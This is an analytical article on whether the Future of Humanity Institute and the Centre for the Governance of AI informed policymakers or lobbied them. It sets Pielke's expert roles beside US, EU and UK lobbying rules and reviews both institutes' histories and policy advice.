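# The Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI: informing policymakers or lobbying them

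## The two institutes and the line between informing and lobbying

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group in the Faculty of Philosophy at the University of Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study large questions about the future of civilisation, including human extinction, and it closed in 2024. Sandberg (2024), one of its long-serving researchers, writes in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that it had three salaried researchers besides the director in its early days and peaked at around 40 people just before the pandemic.

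The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside FHI as the Governance of AI Program, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe set up in 2017. GovAI says it was founded in 2018 and became an independent non-profit in 2021. Much of its research concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Under its present director, Ben Garfinkel, it spent $11.9 million in 2025 and ended that year with 40 full-time staff, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In late 2026 its *Team* page listed 60 people.

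Both organisations presented themselves as researchers who help decision-makers choose well. GovAI, for instance, wrote in its annual report that decision-makers often lack a full picture of their policy options and the trade-offs, and offered analysis to fill the gap. Both also recommended particular policies. Whether doing so counts as informing governments or lobbying them depends largely on how those terms are defined, and people and laws define them differently.

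### Four steps on a scale

Informing means giving decision-makers evidence, options and trade-offs without pressing for one choice. Advising means recommending a course of action to a decision-maker, often at their request. Advocacy means working to get a particular policy adopted, in public or private. Lobbying, as defined by the law that applies, means trying to influence legislation or official decisions.

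The scale runs roughly from less pressure to more, but lobbying fits oddly at the top because its definition depends on the jurisdiction. A statute may cover polite advice or exclude a loud campaign. A careful reader can usually tell whether a document informs, advises or advocates from its text and from what its author did with it. Even these lower steps can overlap, though. A memo that lists three options in neutral prose and then explains why two of them are unworkable is advice in the form of information.

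### Pielke's four roles for experts

The political scientist Roger Pielke offered the best-known vocabulary for this problem in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He sorted experts into four ideal types along two axes. One axis is a view of science: either researchers produce knowledge and leave others to use it, or the users help decide what knowledge is worth producing. The other axis is a view of democracy. According to a review in *American Scientist*, Pielke named its two ends after James Madison and the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. Madison saw politics as a contest between interest groups that scientists may join like anyone else. In Schattschneider's view, experts clarify the choices and leave others to make them.

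Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, an online series about the framework, describes the four roles as follows:

- The pure scientist does research and stays out of policy. Pielke doubts that many such people exist, since funders expect research to have some relevance.
- The science arbiter answers decision-makers' questions when the methods of science can settle them. Expert advisory committees are the usual case.
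- The issue advocate tries to narrow the available choices, often to a single preferred one.
- The honest broker of policy alternatives tries to clarify the range of choices, or to widen it. Pielke's comparison is with a travel website such as Expedia, which shows people what they could do and leaves the decision to them.

The honest broker is as engaged in policy as the advocate. The advocate narrows the choice for decision-makers, while the broker, in the definition that *Devaluing Science* (Adler, 2007) quotes from Pielke's book, lets them narrow it according to their own preferences and values. Pielke thinks it is very hard for one person to be an honest broker, because everyone has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant, so he recommends leaving the role to committees with a broad membership. A single research institute whose staff share a view of what matters most would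 find this standard hard to meet.

Pielke considers advocacy essential to a healthy democracy but warns against disguising it. In the book's closing chapter, *Making sense of science in policy and politics* (2007), he argued that scientists often describe themselves as pure scientists or science arbiters while using their scientific authority as "a tool of advocacy", a practice he calls stealth issue advocacy. He thinks this harms science as well as policy, because people come to see research as a form of politics. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, he accused the United Nations' climate panel of stealth issue advocacy.

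Pielke's framework fits both ends of the scale well, since arbiters and brokers inform and issue advocates advocate, but it fits the middle badly. If a minister asks an expert, "What would you do?", an honest answer narrows the choice to one. By Pielke's definition that makes the expert an issue advocate, even though the minister asked and can ignore the answer. Pielke insists that there are no further roles, so his framework has no separate role for advising, which was a good part of what FHI and GovAI did for governments.

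### What the law counts as lobbying

GovAI is a US charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, with a British subsidiary, so the US charity rules apply to it directly. They did not apply to FHI, which was part of a British university.

Those rules limit lobbying without forbidding it. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) states that a charity may do some lobbying, but loses its tax-exempt status if attempts to influence legislation make up a "substantial part" of its activities. Because that phrase is vague, a charity can choose to be judged by its spending instead. Under the Internal Revenue Code's *Tax on excess expenditures to influence legislation*, a charity that has opted in pays a 25% tax on any lobbying spending above its limit. The limit is set on a sliding scale based on the charity's total spending. A charity that spent $11.9 million in a year, as GovAI did in 2025, could spend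 roughly $745,000 on lobbying untaxed, including up to a quarter of that sum on appeals to the public.

*Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, a Treasury regulation, gives exact definitions for charities that choose the spending test. It is available in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Direct lobbying is a communication with a legislator, or with an official who helps to formulate legislation, that refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. Specific legislation can include a proposal that nobody has yet introduced as a bill. Grass-roots lobbying is a communication with the public that does the same and also encourages people to act. Asking readers to write to their senators counts as encouragement, and so does just naming the senators who are undecided.

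Two exceptions matter a great deal to research institutes. One protects nonpartisan analysis, study or research, which may even "advocate a particular position or viewpoint" if it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. In one of the regulation's examples, a report qualifies even though it concludes that legislatures should promptly regulate pesticides, because it weighs the costs and benefits of several policies. A project that collects only evidence of the dangers of pesticides, to support pending bans, does not qualify. A study also loses the protection if it directly urges readers to contact legislators.

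The other exception covers technical advice to a governmental body that has asked for it in writing. The IRS page *Private foundation taxable expenditures* lists the conditions, which the charity regulation adopts by reference. The request must come in the name of the body or committee, so a request from one senator is not enough. Every member of the body must have access to the reply. The reply may include opinions on the merits of a bill if the committee asked for them or if they relate directly to its request.

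Comments to executive agencies usually need no exception, because the regulation defines "legislative body" to exclude executive, judicial and administrative bodies. In one of its examples, an organisation sends an agency a complete set of draft rules for licensing day-care providers, which does not count as lobbying. Alliance for Justice, a US association that explains these rules to charities, concludes that a charity may spend any amount on pressing the Environmental Protection Agency for tighter limits on coal plants, while the same effort aimed at a bill in Congress would count as lobbying. An approach to an official does count, however, when its main purpose is to influence legislation that the official is helping to write. A separate statute, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, requires some organisations to register their contacts with senior executive officials as well, though it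 too exempts replies to an agency's published call for comments.

The European Union draws a different line in its Transparency Register, which rests on the *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021*, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021). The agreement covers any activity by an organisation or person that aims to influence EU decision-making or the making or implementation of EU policy or legislation. It lists contributions to consultations, attendance at conferences, communication campaigns, position papers and "carrying out research", provided that influence is the aim. It exempts replies to direct and specific requests from an EU institution for factual information, data or expertise, as well as people who act in a strictly personal capacity.

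Research institutes get no general exemption. *Transparency in European Public Affairs* (Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel, 2025), a presentation by officials of the three EU institutions that run the register, lists academic and research institutions among the non-commercial bodies that must disclose their total budget and sources of funding. Under the agreement, such a body must also name each contributor who gives more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of its budget. Registration is formally voluntary, but Navarro and colleagues explain that an unregistered organisation cannot meet European Commissioners or Commission managers, or speak at European Parliament hearings. The EU rules are meant to let the public see who is lobbying, and they set no limit on how much lobbying an organisation does. The US charity rule does limit lobbying, because tax exemption would otherwise subsidise it. Much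 of the difference in scope between the two systems follows from these different purposes.

UK lobbying law is the narrowest. The Transparency of Lobbying, Non-party Campaigning and Trade Union Administration Act 2014 created a register for consultant lobbyists, whom clients pay to communicate with ministers or the most senior civil servants on their behalf. Staff who speak for their own employer do not have to register, and approaches to ordinary members of Parliament do not count. Charity law in England and Wales adds a looser constraint. A charity may campaign for a change in the law that serves its charitable purpose, but it may not exist for a political purpose.

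### One finding, delivered four ways

An invented case shows how much these tests differ. A researcher at a non-profit institute studies computing-power thresholds, which limit a rule to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. (In 2025, GovAI researchers forecast how many models would exceed various thresholds through 2028.) She finds that one threshold would cover the riskiest models and almost no others. She publishes a paper comparing it with several alternatives, then recommends it in response to an agency's open call for comments. Next, she asks legislators to vote for a clause that contains it. Finally, her institute runs a public campaign for the clause. For each legal test, the audience is assumed to be in the relevant jurisdiction.

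| Delivery | Step on the scale | Pielke's role | Lobbying by a US charity? | Within the EU register's scope? | Within the UK register's scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Informing | Science arbiter or honest broker | No | Only if the aim is to influence EU policy | No |
| Reply to the agency | Advising | Issue advocate | No | Yes | No |
| Request to legislators | Advocacy | Issue advocate | Yes, direct | Yes | No |
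| Public campaign | Advocacy | Issue advocate | Yes, grass-roots, if it urges people to act | Yes | No |

The laws conflict most sharply over the reply to the agency. In Washington it is not lobbying under the charity rule, however strongly she argues for the threshold. In Brussels it falls within the register's scope, because the agreement expressly names consultations and an open call to everyone is hardly a "direct and specific" request to her. The EU exemption would have applied if the Commission had written to her alone to ask for her data. An institute that submits the same text in both places could therefore truthfully deny lobbying in Washington but have to register as an interest representative in Brussels.

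Whether the campaign counts as lobbying depends on its wording. Advertisements that praise the clause normally don't count as lobbying under the US rule if they neither ask anyone to do anything nor name wavering legislators, although paid advertisements in the mass media during the two weeks before a vote on a highly publicised bill are an exception. If the institute mails the paper to thousands of supporters with a plea to write to Congress, what it spent on the paper in the preceding six months may become lobbying expenditure too. It can avoid this by first distributing the paper widely without the plea, which shows that lobbying was not the main reason for writing it.

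The researcher's request for votes is lobbying in the everyday sense and under both the US and EU tests. The UK register does not cover it, because she speaks for her own institute and addresses legislators instead of ministers.

The law and Pielke can classify the paper differently. Suppose she adds a last page urging Congress to pass the clause. Pielke would then call her an issue advocate, though an open one. Under the US regulation the paper is still nonpartisan analysis, provided that she treats the alternatives fairly and does not tell readers to lobby. Suppose instead that she never mentions the clause, but compares her threshold only with alternatives she knows to be weak. This is close to what Pielke means by stealth advocacy, but the US rule does not cover it. A paper that refers to no specific legislation cannot be a lobbying communication, so it does not need the exception for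 nonpartisan analysis, and its fairness is never tested. The EU register would cover the paper if she wrote it to influence EU policy, but the public would learn from the registration only who funds her institute, not which alternatives she left out.

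## FHI and its AI governance programme at Oxford, 2005 to 2024

From the start, FHI wanted its research to be useful outside universities. In its first progress report, from April 2006, Bostrom wrote that the institute chose questions where new insights would do most to improve "humanity's ability to navigate its future". Sandberg quotes this in the final report and adds that the approach favoured both field-building and "a form of advocacy once important insights came about".

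As Sandberg explains it, this advocacy was fairly mild. Staff took an insight to whoever might need it, including policymakers and entrepreneurs, and tried to make them aware of the issue. That is less than pushing for a particular policy, since a researcher can persuade a minister to worry about engineered pandemics without asking for any law. But it is not neutral, because ministers have limited attention and FHI wanted more of it for the dangers its own researchers ranked highest.

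FHI's main early funder also encouraged policy work. The Oxford Martin School, an interdisciplinary body that the entrepreneur James Martin endowed at the university, supplied about 60% of FHI's money up to 2016. According to Sandberg, the School wanted researchers to go beyond excellent research and answer the "so what?" question of how their work could change the world, and it was happy to support policy outreach by those who could.

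### Stated goals

An appendix to Sandberg's report traces how FHI described itself over the years. In October 2005 FHI said on its website that it aimed to become humanity's best effort at "understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". Two years later it also wanted to work out how people could better "respond to radical change". In 2008 it more blandly promised excellent scholarship on big questions. In 2011 it gave its goal as "to clarify the choices that will shape humanity's long-term future", which is close to Pielke's description of an honest broker.

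Among themselves, staff described FHI's purpose differently. At a strategy meeting in 2011 they called FHI "primarily about improving the future of humanity", and they did not consider adding "understanding" until 2014. The public wording then also shifted towards improving the future. From 2016 FHI said it sought to work where it could make "the greatest positive difference", and from 2017 that it explored what people could do now "to ensure a long flourishing future". A similar sentence was still on its website in 2022, when FHI lost the ability to edit the site.

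Sandberg thinks FHI's goals stayed fairly clear and that it always pursued them through research. Some of the changes to the goals may reflect little more than a redesigned website. But an institute that wants to ensure a good future, rather than only clarify choices, has a reason to care which option a government picks, and this makes it harder to remain an honest broker. Even so, no version of the goals named a policy that FHI wanted.

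### The policy record

Much of the policy work that Sandberg lists came by invitation. The UK parliament invited eight FHI researchers to present, including Bostrom, Dafoe and the philosopher Toby Ord. Dafoe also presented to the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. In October 2015 Bostrom spoke at the United Nations about AI and international security. Sandberg calls this an invitation to address the General Assembly, but *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a history by the journalist Ough, describes a smaller event, a briefing to a UN committee.

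A witness who answers an invitation is usually informing or advising, but can also press for a policy. Sandberg records that the researchers spoke, but not what they asked for.

FHI staff also wrote for governments and worked alongside them:

- In 2014 Ord and Nick Beckstead contributed a chapter on existential risk from new technologies to the annual report of the UK government's chief scientific adviser.
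- A workshop with Finland's foreign ministry led to a 2017 report on existential risk and diplomacy.
- In December 2017 FHI attended a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva as a non-governmental organisation.
- During the COVID-19 pandemic, FHI researchers set up a forecasting project that gave tailored analysis to officials from several governments and reached 10,000 users a day.
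- Ord wrote a piece on existential risk for the UN's 2020 *Human Development Report*, and gave the Secretary-General's office advice on the same subject and on the interests of future generations.

In 2021 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* to the UN General Assembly. Several junior researchers also went on secondment to government.

The clearest case of FHI staff recommending policy is *Future Proof* (2021), a report on the UK's resilience to extreme risks. Ord and several colleagues wrote it with outside co-authors, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, published it. *Future Proof* went beyond informing because it advised the UK government on what to do. In Pielke's scheme, that made Ord and his co-authors issue advocates, though open ones. It would count as advocacy in the stricter sense if they then worked to get the recommendations adopted.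 Sandberg reports only that the Paymaster General, a UK minister, mentioned the report favourably in a speech, which shows that the government noticed it but not that it changed any policy.

In the same year two of the authors, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung, also helped to write a very different document, a review of the US government's existing tools for shaping AI. According to GovAI's summary, the review describes each tool's legal basis and past uses, then assesses how plausibly the government could apply it to AI. This is almost purely informing. The same researchers could evidently do both kinds of work within a few months, so it makes more sense to classify each document than to classify the people or the institute.

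### The case for research first

On AI, people at FHI were at first much more reluctant to recommend anything. In 2017, the year Dafoe set up the governance programme, there was wide agreement in and around it that pressing governments for particular AI policies would be premature. The reasoning ran roughly as follows:

1. Good AI policy depends on strategic questions, such as whether advanced AI will arrive gradually or suddenly, and whether one developer or many will have it.
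2. These questions were so tangled that researchers had not yet managed to state them clearly, and few people had a talent for untangling them.
3. Until somebody did, nobody could say whether governments should, for example, tighten or loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, set up a national AI laboratory or impose strict liability for AI accidents.
4. Mistakes would be hard to undo. A group that has just lobbied for a law will struggle to get the opposite law passed, and an arms race is easier to start than to stop.
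5. People who cared about the problem should therefore hold back from most concrete proposals. In the meantime they should build up their skills and take positions of influence, especially in government, so that they could act quickly once the research pointed somewhere.

This plan postponed lobbying. Its supporters expected to need many people later, including lobbyists and political staff, and wanted them in place beforehand.

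Dafoe (2018) made the case for research more urgently in *AI Governance*, the programme's research agenda. He wrote that leaders of governments and firms were already asking for guidance, while scholars were paying the subject almost no attention. He asked readers to imagine that in a year's time a leading AI laboratory concludes that a big push could give it superhuman abilities in strategic areas within 6 to 24 months. He saw the field's task as working out beforehand what to advise laboratories, governments and the public in such a case. He divided the research into three clusters: what is technically possible, how firms, governments and publics will behave, and what institutions would ideally govern the transition.

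Dafoe (2020) made a different case for the research in *AI Governance*, an essay with the same main title. Dafoe argued that someone, perhaps a chief executive or a head of state, will eventually make the important decisions, and that research is valuable if it produces assets that help them decide well. A written answer to a question is only one such asset. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lay in the others, which include a larger field, more competent researchers, junior staff whom the field has trained and placed, and "intellectual authority and prestige" for people with thoughtful views on long-term risks.

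Dafoe's main example was the control of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. But when governments tried to agree on it in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on espionage, bluffs, disputes over Eastern Europe and the quirks of a few individuals. Even someone who had known all the technical details in advance could not have written the right plan. Dafoe inferred that any plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead is "almost guaranteed to fail", although people learn a great deal from trying to write one. The field would need experts who could adapt their knowledge to the situation and whom those in power trusted.

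This is a strategy for gaining influence as well as knowledge. It need not involve lobbying, and a government that consults such an expert may well get better advice as a result. But part of the purpose of building up the expert's standing was to get governments to listen to people who worried about long-term risks. An honest broker would also want governments to hear from people who worried less.

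### Did nobody know what to ask for?

Even in 2017, supporters of waiting made a few exceptions. They thought governments could safely fund safety research, commit to developing AI for the common good and avoid arms races. More tentatively, they suggested funding joint international research projects in neutral countries. None of this gives a minister much to act on. There are many ways to try to avoid an arms race, and a large international project could leak information or make AI more of a political issue. The premise that nobody knew what to ask for therefore seems about right for detailed legislation.

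It is weaker as a reason for staying silent altogether. Other groups were not going to wait, and China had already published a national AI strategy in 2017. If early laws are hard to reverse, they are hard to reverse whoever proposes them, which is a reason to speak early as well as to hold back. Publishing a tentative proposal also lets critics find its faults before a government adopts it. Leaders were already asking for guidance, as Dafoe reported in 2018, so researchers who declined to give any left it to others to answer.

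Dafoe's 2020 essay poses another problem for the 2017 plan. If plans made years ahead nearly always fail, research cannot be expected to settle what governments should do well before they have to act. The right request may become clear only around the time of the decision, and an adviser who waits for certainty will then be too late to influence it.

FHI's researchers had contributed to government reports on risks other than AI since 2014, and they soon began making proposals about AI too. In 2020 several of them proposed a "windfall clause", a mechanism for spreading the benefits of advanced AI widely instead of leaving them with private firms. By June 2021 Ord, Leung and Anderljung had co-written the AI chapter of *Future Proof*. The strategic questions of 2017 were still mostly open by then, which suggests that researchers could make useful recommendations without answering them. Uncertainty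 was a good reason to avoid detailed rules that might lock in a mistake, but researchers could still reasonably suggest measures that a government could later reverse.

### The break with Oxford

While its policy work was growing, FHI was losing the ability to hire people to do it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by a co-founder of Facebook and his wife, gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. According to Sandberg, the donation behind the second grant was then the largest in the Faculty of Philosophy's history, but much of it went unspent. He blames the faculty's limited capacity to process hiring, and the later freezes. From 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising funds, though Ough reports that staff occasionally negotiated exceptions to the hiring freeze. One administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing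 308 emails, the number needed to get one small, already approved grant into FHI's account.

GovAI, the governance programme, left Oxford in 2021, before FHI closed. It had a core team of nine researchers in 2020, with 21 affiliates and collaborators, and Sandberg says it eventually became FHI's largest team. He says it left to escape "bureaucratic restrictions" imposed by the faculty's administration. In its report for 2021, GovAI thanked Oxford for an excellent initial home and did not say why it had left, but it listed greater flexibility in hiring, fundraising and running programmes as a significant result. It had raised $3.8 million for the coming years and planned to use its new freedom partly to explore more policy development work. Leaving Oxford therefore probably made it easier for GovAI to advise governments, although neither Sandberg nor GovAI suggests that the university had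 objected to such work.

FHI itself stayed at Oxford. Its senior staff considered leaving Oxford, joining one of the colleges or moving to the Faculty of Physics, but they valued the connection with the university and none of the plans succeeded. In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Its closing statement described "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty, while Sandberg described "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy".

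The university has said very little about the closure. It answered Ough's detailed questions with a general statement that it regularly considers the best structures for academic research, had decided to close FHI after doing so, and recognised the institute's important contribution. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of operational capacity to manage the institute.

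Ough's own account spreads the blame more widely:

- **Conduct.** FHI had a reputation for being uncooperative. Staff travelled without risk assessments and used Gmail instead of the university's system, and once left the faculty paying for a guest's forgotten SIM card.
- **Values.** The faculty prized peer-reviewed papers in leading journals. A former assistant director said that FHI prized "cool ideas that could improve the world".
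- **Management.** Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter he wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thinks it set FHI back by about a year.
- **Pressure from a donor.** FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy. According to staff, this went down badly.
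- **Scandal.** In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996. The university suspended him and investigated, and in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist. Bostrom says that he asked whether the email had influenced the decision to close FHI, and that the university said it had not.

Most of Ough's sources worked at FHI, and the chair of the faculty declined to comment. Ough's magazine also receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest donor. The evidence therefore favours FHI. Its criticisms of FHI are easier to believe because they come largely from people with reasons to blame Oxford. FHI's research subject is unlikely to fully explain its closure, because the Global Priorities Institute, which also studied big questions about the future, outlived it in the same faculty.

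Neither Sandberg nor Ough lists policy advocacy among the causes, but the dispute hindered policy work. Jan Kulveit, who led the COVID-19 forecasting project, wanted to extend it to the whole world and had an offer of philanthropic money. Accepting the grant through the university proved too difficult, and the expansion never happened.

### What Sandberg claimed, admitted and advised

Sandberg mostly credits FHI's governance work with developing ideas and building a field. He writes that its researchers noticed early that competition between AI projects could lead them to neglect safety, and that they modelled how "winner-takes-all" contests might reward haste. He says that after the programme's launch and first research agenda, AI governance had "a name, a plan, and a home at FHI". He also points to an influential 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, surveys of AI researchers, and a study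 by Jeffrey Ding that corrected misconceptions about China's AI capabilities. He concludes that world leaders now take seriously a subject long regarded as eccentric. He does not claim that this work caused any government to pass a law.

The failures he admits concern how FHI was run. It did not invest enough in university politics to form a stable relationship with its faculty, several times misjudged how other parts of the university would receive what it said, and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. Bostrom's longest remark in the report is about the "heroic efforts" of the administrators who kept it going, one of whom worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time.

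Sandberg advises anyone who wants to start another FHI to look for long-term funding with few restrictions on topic, hire curious people from many disciplines and tolerate eccentrics. He recommends using short contracts to take chances on people (FHI extended only about 30% of these contracts), holding few planning meetings and constantly focusing on which topics are important. He also warns successors not to ignore university politics.

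None of the failures or advice in Sandberg's report concerns policy advocacy. He does not discuss when an institute should recommend a policy, how it should separate its views from its evidence, or what it owes to people who disagree with its priorities. He may have seen no problem there, or he may have been preoccupied with the quarrel with Oxford.

*The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), a book that retells FHI's history, quotes Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there. She considers Bostrom's stubbornness a virtue in a philosopher but not in the head of an institute that had to navigate a "deeply political" landscape. She also thinks a good part of FHI's research was of low quality and may even have harmed efforts to understand and act on global risk. She objects to treating AI, pandemics and climate change as separate dangers when the same institutions and incentives help to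 produce them all. According to Ough, FHI usually replied that studying these deeper causes is valid but unlikely to bring quick results, especially for a small institution.

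## GovAI's advice to governments and companies since 2021

When GovAI left Oxford and relaunched as a non-profit, it listed "advising decision-makers" among its core activities, alongside research, seminars and a fellowship programme, and promised to explore giving more advice. It later called 2024, and then 2025, its most active year yet for policy engagement. Over the same period, it described its purpose in increasingly modest terms.

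### From shaping AI to informing decision-makers

At its relaunch, GovAI said it was "building a global research community" to help humanity navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), Garfinkel, the director, wrote that it existed to "positively shape AI's lasting impact" by improving the decisions of important institutions. In the *Annual Report 2024* (2025), he kept the aim of improving decisions but no longer mentioned shaping AI's impact. In the report for 2025, he again wrote of navigating the transition, but said GovAI was helping decision-makers, rather than humanity, to do so.

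The reports' closing lines changed in the same direction. In the 2023 report, GovAI promised to do everything in its power to "ensure the safe development of AI and steer it towards a positive future". In the next report, it promised to do everything it could to help decisions "be made well".

FHI's public wording had moved from clarifying choices towards ensuring a good future. GovAI's later wording is closer to informing, but its mission, as given in *Centre for the Governance of AI Inc* on the US charity-rating site Charity Navigator, is still to shape AI's lasting impact by supporting informed and effective decisions. GovAI may therefore have changed its language more than its purpose. "Better decisions" also needs a standard. An honest broker would judge a decision by the decision-maker's own goals, whereas an institute founded to manage the risks of advanced AI has views about which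 goals matter.

### The Policy Team

In 2017 people in and around the governance programme mostly agreed that it was too early to press for particular AI policies. By 2022 its head of policy thought the field needed more concrete proposals. In *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team*, published on 1 August, Anderljung (2022) wrote that there was too little rigorous work on what governments and AI laboratories should do "in the next few years". The new team would mainly develop policy from a long-run perspective. It would also spend some time "advising and advocating for recommendations", but expected to "lean heavily on other actors for that".

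The team had three members and, in the full announcement on the website of GovAI, three initial subjects:

- **Computing power.** Lennart Heim specialised in whether governments could use control of computing hardware to monitor AI capabilities, restrict access to them or identify systems that need close scrutiny.
- **Corporate governance.** Jonas Schuett (now Jonas Freund) specialised in how AI companies should manage risk, including how boards could oversee management and how to design an ethics board.
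- **Regulation.** The team would ask which present-day rules would do most to manage the risks of advanced AI, and whether regulators should target foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build other products.

Anderljung also listed the methods the team would try. One was to "back-chain", which meant starting from a desirable outcome, such as effective international treaties on AI, and working backwards to the policies that would make it more likely. Others were to prepare for a particular event, such as an American investment in AI on the scale of the Apollo programme, and to evaluate other people's existing recommendations. The team would also advise decision-makers directly, for instance on the design of a national research computing facility in the United States.

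These methods fall at different points on the scale from informing to lobbying. A researcher can evaluate someone else's proposal quite neutrally, but back-chaining cannot be neutral because the researcher chooses the outcome first and then looks for policies that serve it. That is a sensible way to write recommendations, and Anderljung was open about it, but the result is issue advocacy in Pielke's sense.

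The plan to leave most advocacy to others is harder to assess, because Anderljung did not say who they were. GovAI's own staff would mostly advise, but they would be writing recommendations that the team expected other groups to press for. GovAI later advertised for a project manager to "facilitate" the team's policy engagement. The advertisement, *Policy Team Project Manager*, described "developing concrete recommendations" for regulators and AI companies as one way GovAI pursued its mission.

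In 2024 GovAI restructured its Policy Team and moved to what it called a more flexible model based on workstreams. Heim had already left for the research organisation RAND. Anderljung became director of policy and research, with responsibility beyond the old team, and Schuett went on to lead a group on risk management. GovAI continued its policy work after giving up the team, but with policy and research under one director, it no longer had a Policy Team that separated the people who made recommendations from other staff. According to GovAI's staff list, by late 2026 Anderljung had become a principal researcher and John Halstead was director of research.

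### Whose advice is it?

GovAI's 2024 report ends with five policy recommendations, which GovAI says "reflect the views of individual GovAI researchers, rather than the views of the organization". This suggests that GovAI has no institutional position on the subjects its staff advise on.

The rule does not appear in every report. The 2023 report has a similar list of seven items without the disclaimer, and the 2025 report has neither the disclaimer nor a separate list of policy advice. Researchers may well have worked under the same understanding throughout, but readers of these two reports would not learn of it.

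There are good reasons for such a rule. Universities work in much the same way, and it lets researchers publish without first agreeing on a common position or making a junior researcher defend a colleague's proposal. The rule would be most convincing if GovAI staff sometimes gave governments conflicting advice. The five items from 2024 don't show whether they do, because each deals with a different question.

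The rule is weaker when senior people sign. Anderljung signed four of the five items while he was in charge of policy and research and sat on the board of GovAI's British subsidiary. An official who received his comments could reasonably take them as GovAI's position. GovAI encouraged this reading elsewhere in the same report by presenting the responses as part of its own engagement with the US government, while leaving responsibility for their content with individuals.

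Garfinkel signed none of the five, but he and Anderljung were among six authors of a piece on what the second international AI safety summit should achieve. GovAI listed it as "short analysis", outside the section that the disclaimer covers. Since the director and the head of policy jointly recommended goals for the summit without a disclaimer, the piece seems little different from an official GovAI position.

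### One organisation in law

The disclaimer also makes little difference under lobbying law, which applies to organisations as well as individuals. If a charity pays its staff to lobby, the spending counts as the charity's, whether or not its board shares their views.

After leaving Oxford, GovAI operated under a fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures, a charity that provided its legal status and administration. In 2024 GovAI finished separating from Effective Ventures and set up a US charity and a British non-profit company that the charity wholly controls. Its advisory board became a formal board of directors. Dafoe and Ajeya Cotra left, and Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh joined Toby Ord, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. This structure was still in place in July 2026, when GovAI (2026) updated its privacy notice.

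US charities must disclose lobbying in their annual tax returns. Charity Navigator had not received the public data it needs to rate GovAI. GovAI's own reports divide its spending into categories such as staff, premises and travel, and give no figure for lobbying. Even a declared figure of zero would reveal little about GovAI's influence, because much of its documented advice in Washington went to executive agencies, and charities generally do not have to report comments to agencies as lobbying.

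### Making the case for regulation

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper from 2023, is the clearest example of GovAI researchers recommending a policy that nobody had specifically asked them for. Anderljung was the first of 24 authors, several of them from GovAI. They argued that frontier models pose an unusual problem for regulators, for three reasons:

1. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly.
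2. Developers cannot reliably prevent people from misusing a model once it is in use.
3. It is difficult to stop the capabilities from spreading.

From this they concluded that industry self-regulation was an important first step but would not be enough. Governments would need to help create standards and make companies comply with them. The options they considered included giving supervisory authorities enforcement powers and requiring developers to get licences for frontier models. They also proposed a first set of safety standards.

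GovAI described the paper as one of the earliest and most thorough treatments of "the case for regulating frontier AI systems", and said it also noted the downsides. That description fits open issue advocacy. The authors discussed several ways to regulate but had already rejected leaving the matter to companies. Under the US charity rule, the paper would probably not count as lobbying, since a general argument for licensing need not take a view on specific legislation.

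Some of the authors then made the argument to a wider audience. Anderljung and the economist Anton Korinek wrote an article with the same main title as the paper for *Lawfare*, an online publication on law and national security. Anderljung also co-wrote *How to Prevent an AI Catastrophe* for *Foreign Affairs*. Witnesses cited the original paper in testimony to both houses of Congress. This roughly matches the division of labour that Anderljung had described in 2022, although the citations do not show that GovAI arranged them.

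GovAI researchers later examined the weaknesses of their own proposal. In 2024 they published work on how regulation of frontier models may fail as capabilities spread to more developers, and on how society might adapt instead. An organisation that only wanted to get licensing adopted would have had little reason to publish this work.

### Open comments and private memos

GovAI usually advises US agencies by responding to public requests for comment. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and guidance, published a draft on managing the risk that people will misuse powerful general-purpose models, and five GovAI researchers, including Schuett and Anderljung, sent comments. That year Anderljung and Sam Manning also commented on a plan by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to require reports on the development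 of advanced models and computing clusters.

NIST and the Bureau had asked the general public for comments, and GovAI chose which requests to answer. GovAI listed its responses under "policy advice" and described them in its disclaimer as recommendations, so they count as advising. The researchers were also not neutral about the subject. Three of the five who wrote to NIST had co-written a paper that year in favour of "safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Experts often have prior commitments of this kind, but NIST could weigh the researchers' comments against those of companies and critics.

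GovAI's published lists may understate how much it advises the UK government. Of the seven items of policy advice in its 2023 report, six were for US bodies and one, a response to a review of computing resources, was for the UK. But GovAI wrote in the same report that it had given UK policymakers "extensive advice", including a number of memos, while the government was preparing the first global AI Safety Summit and setting up its AI Safety Institute. GovAI also lent the government staff and spoke at the summit.

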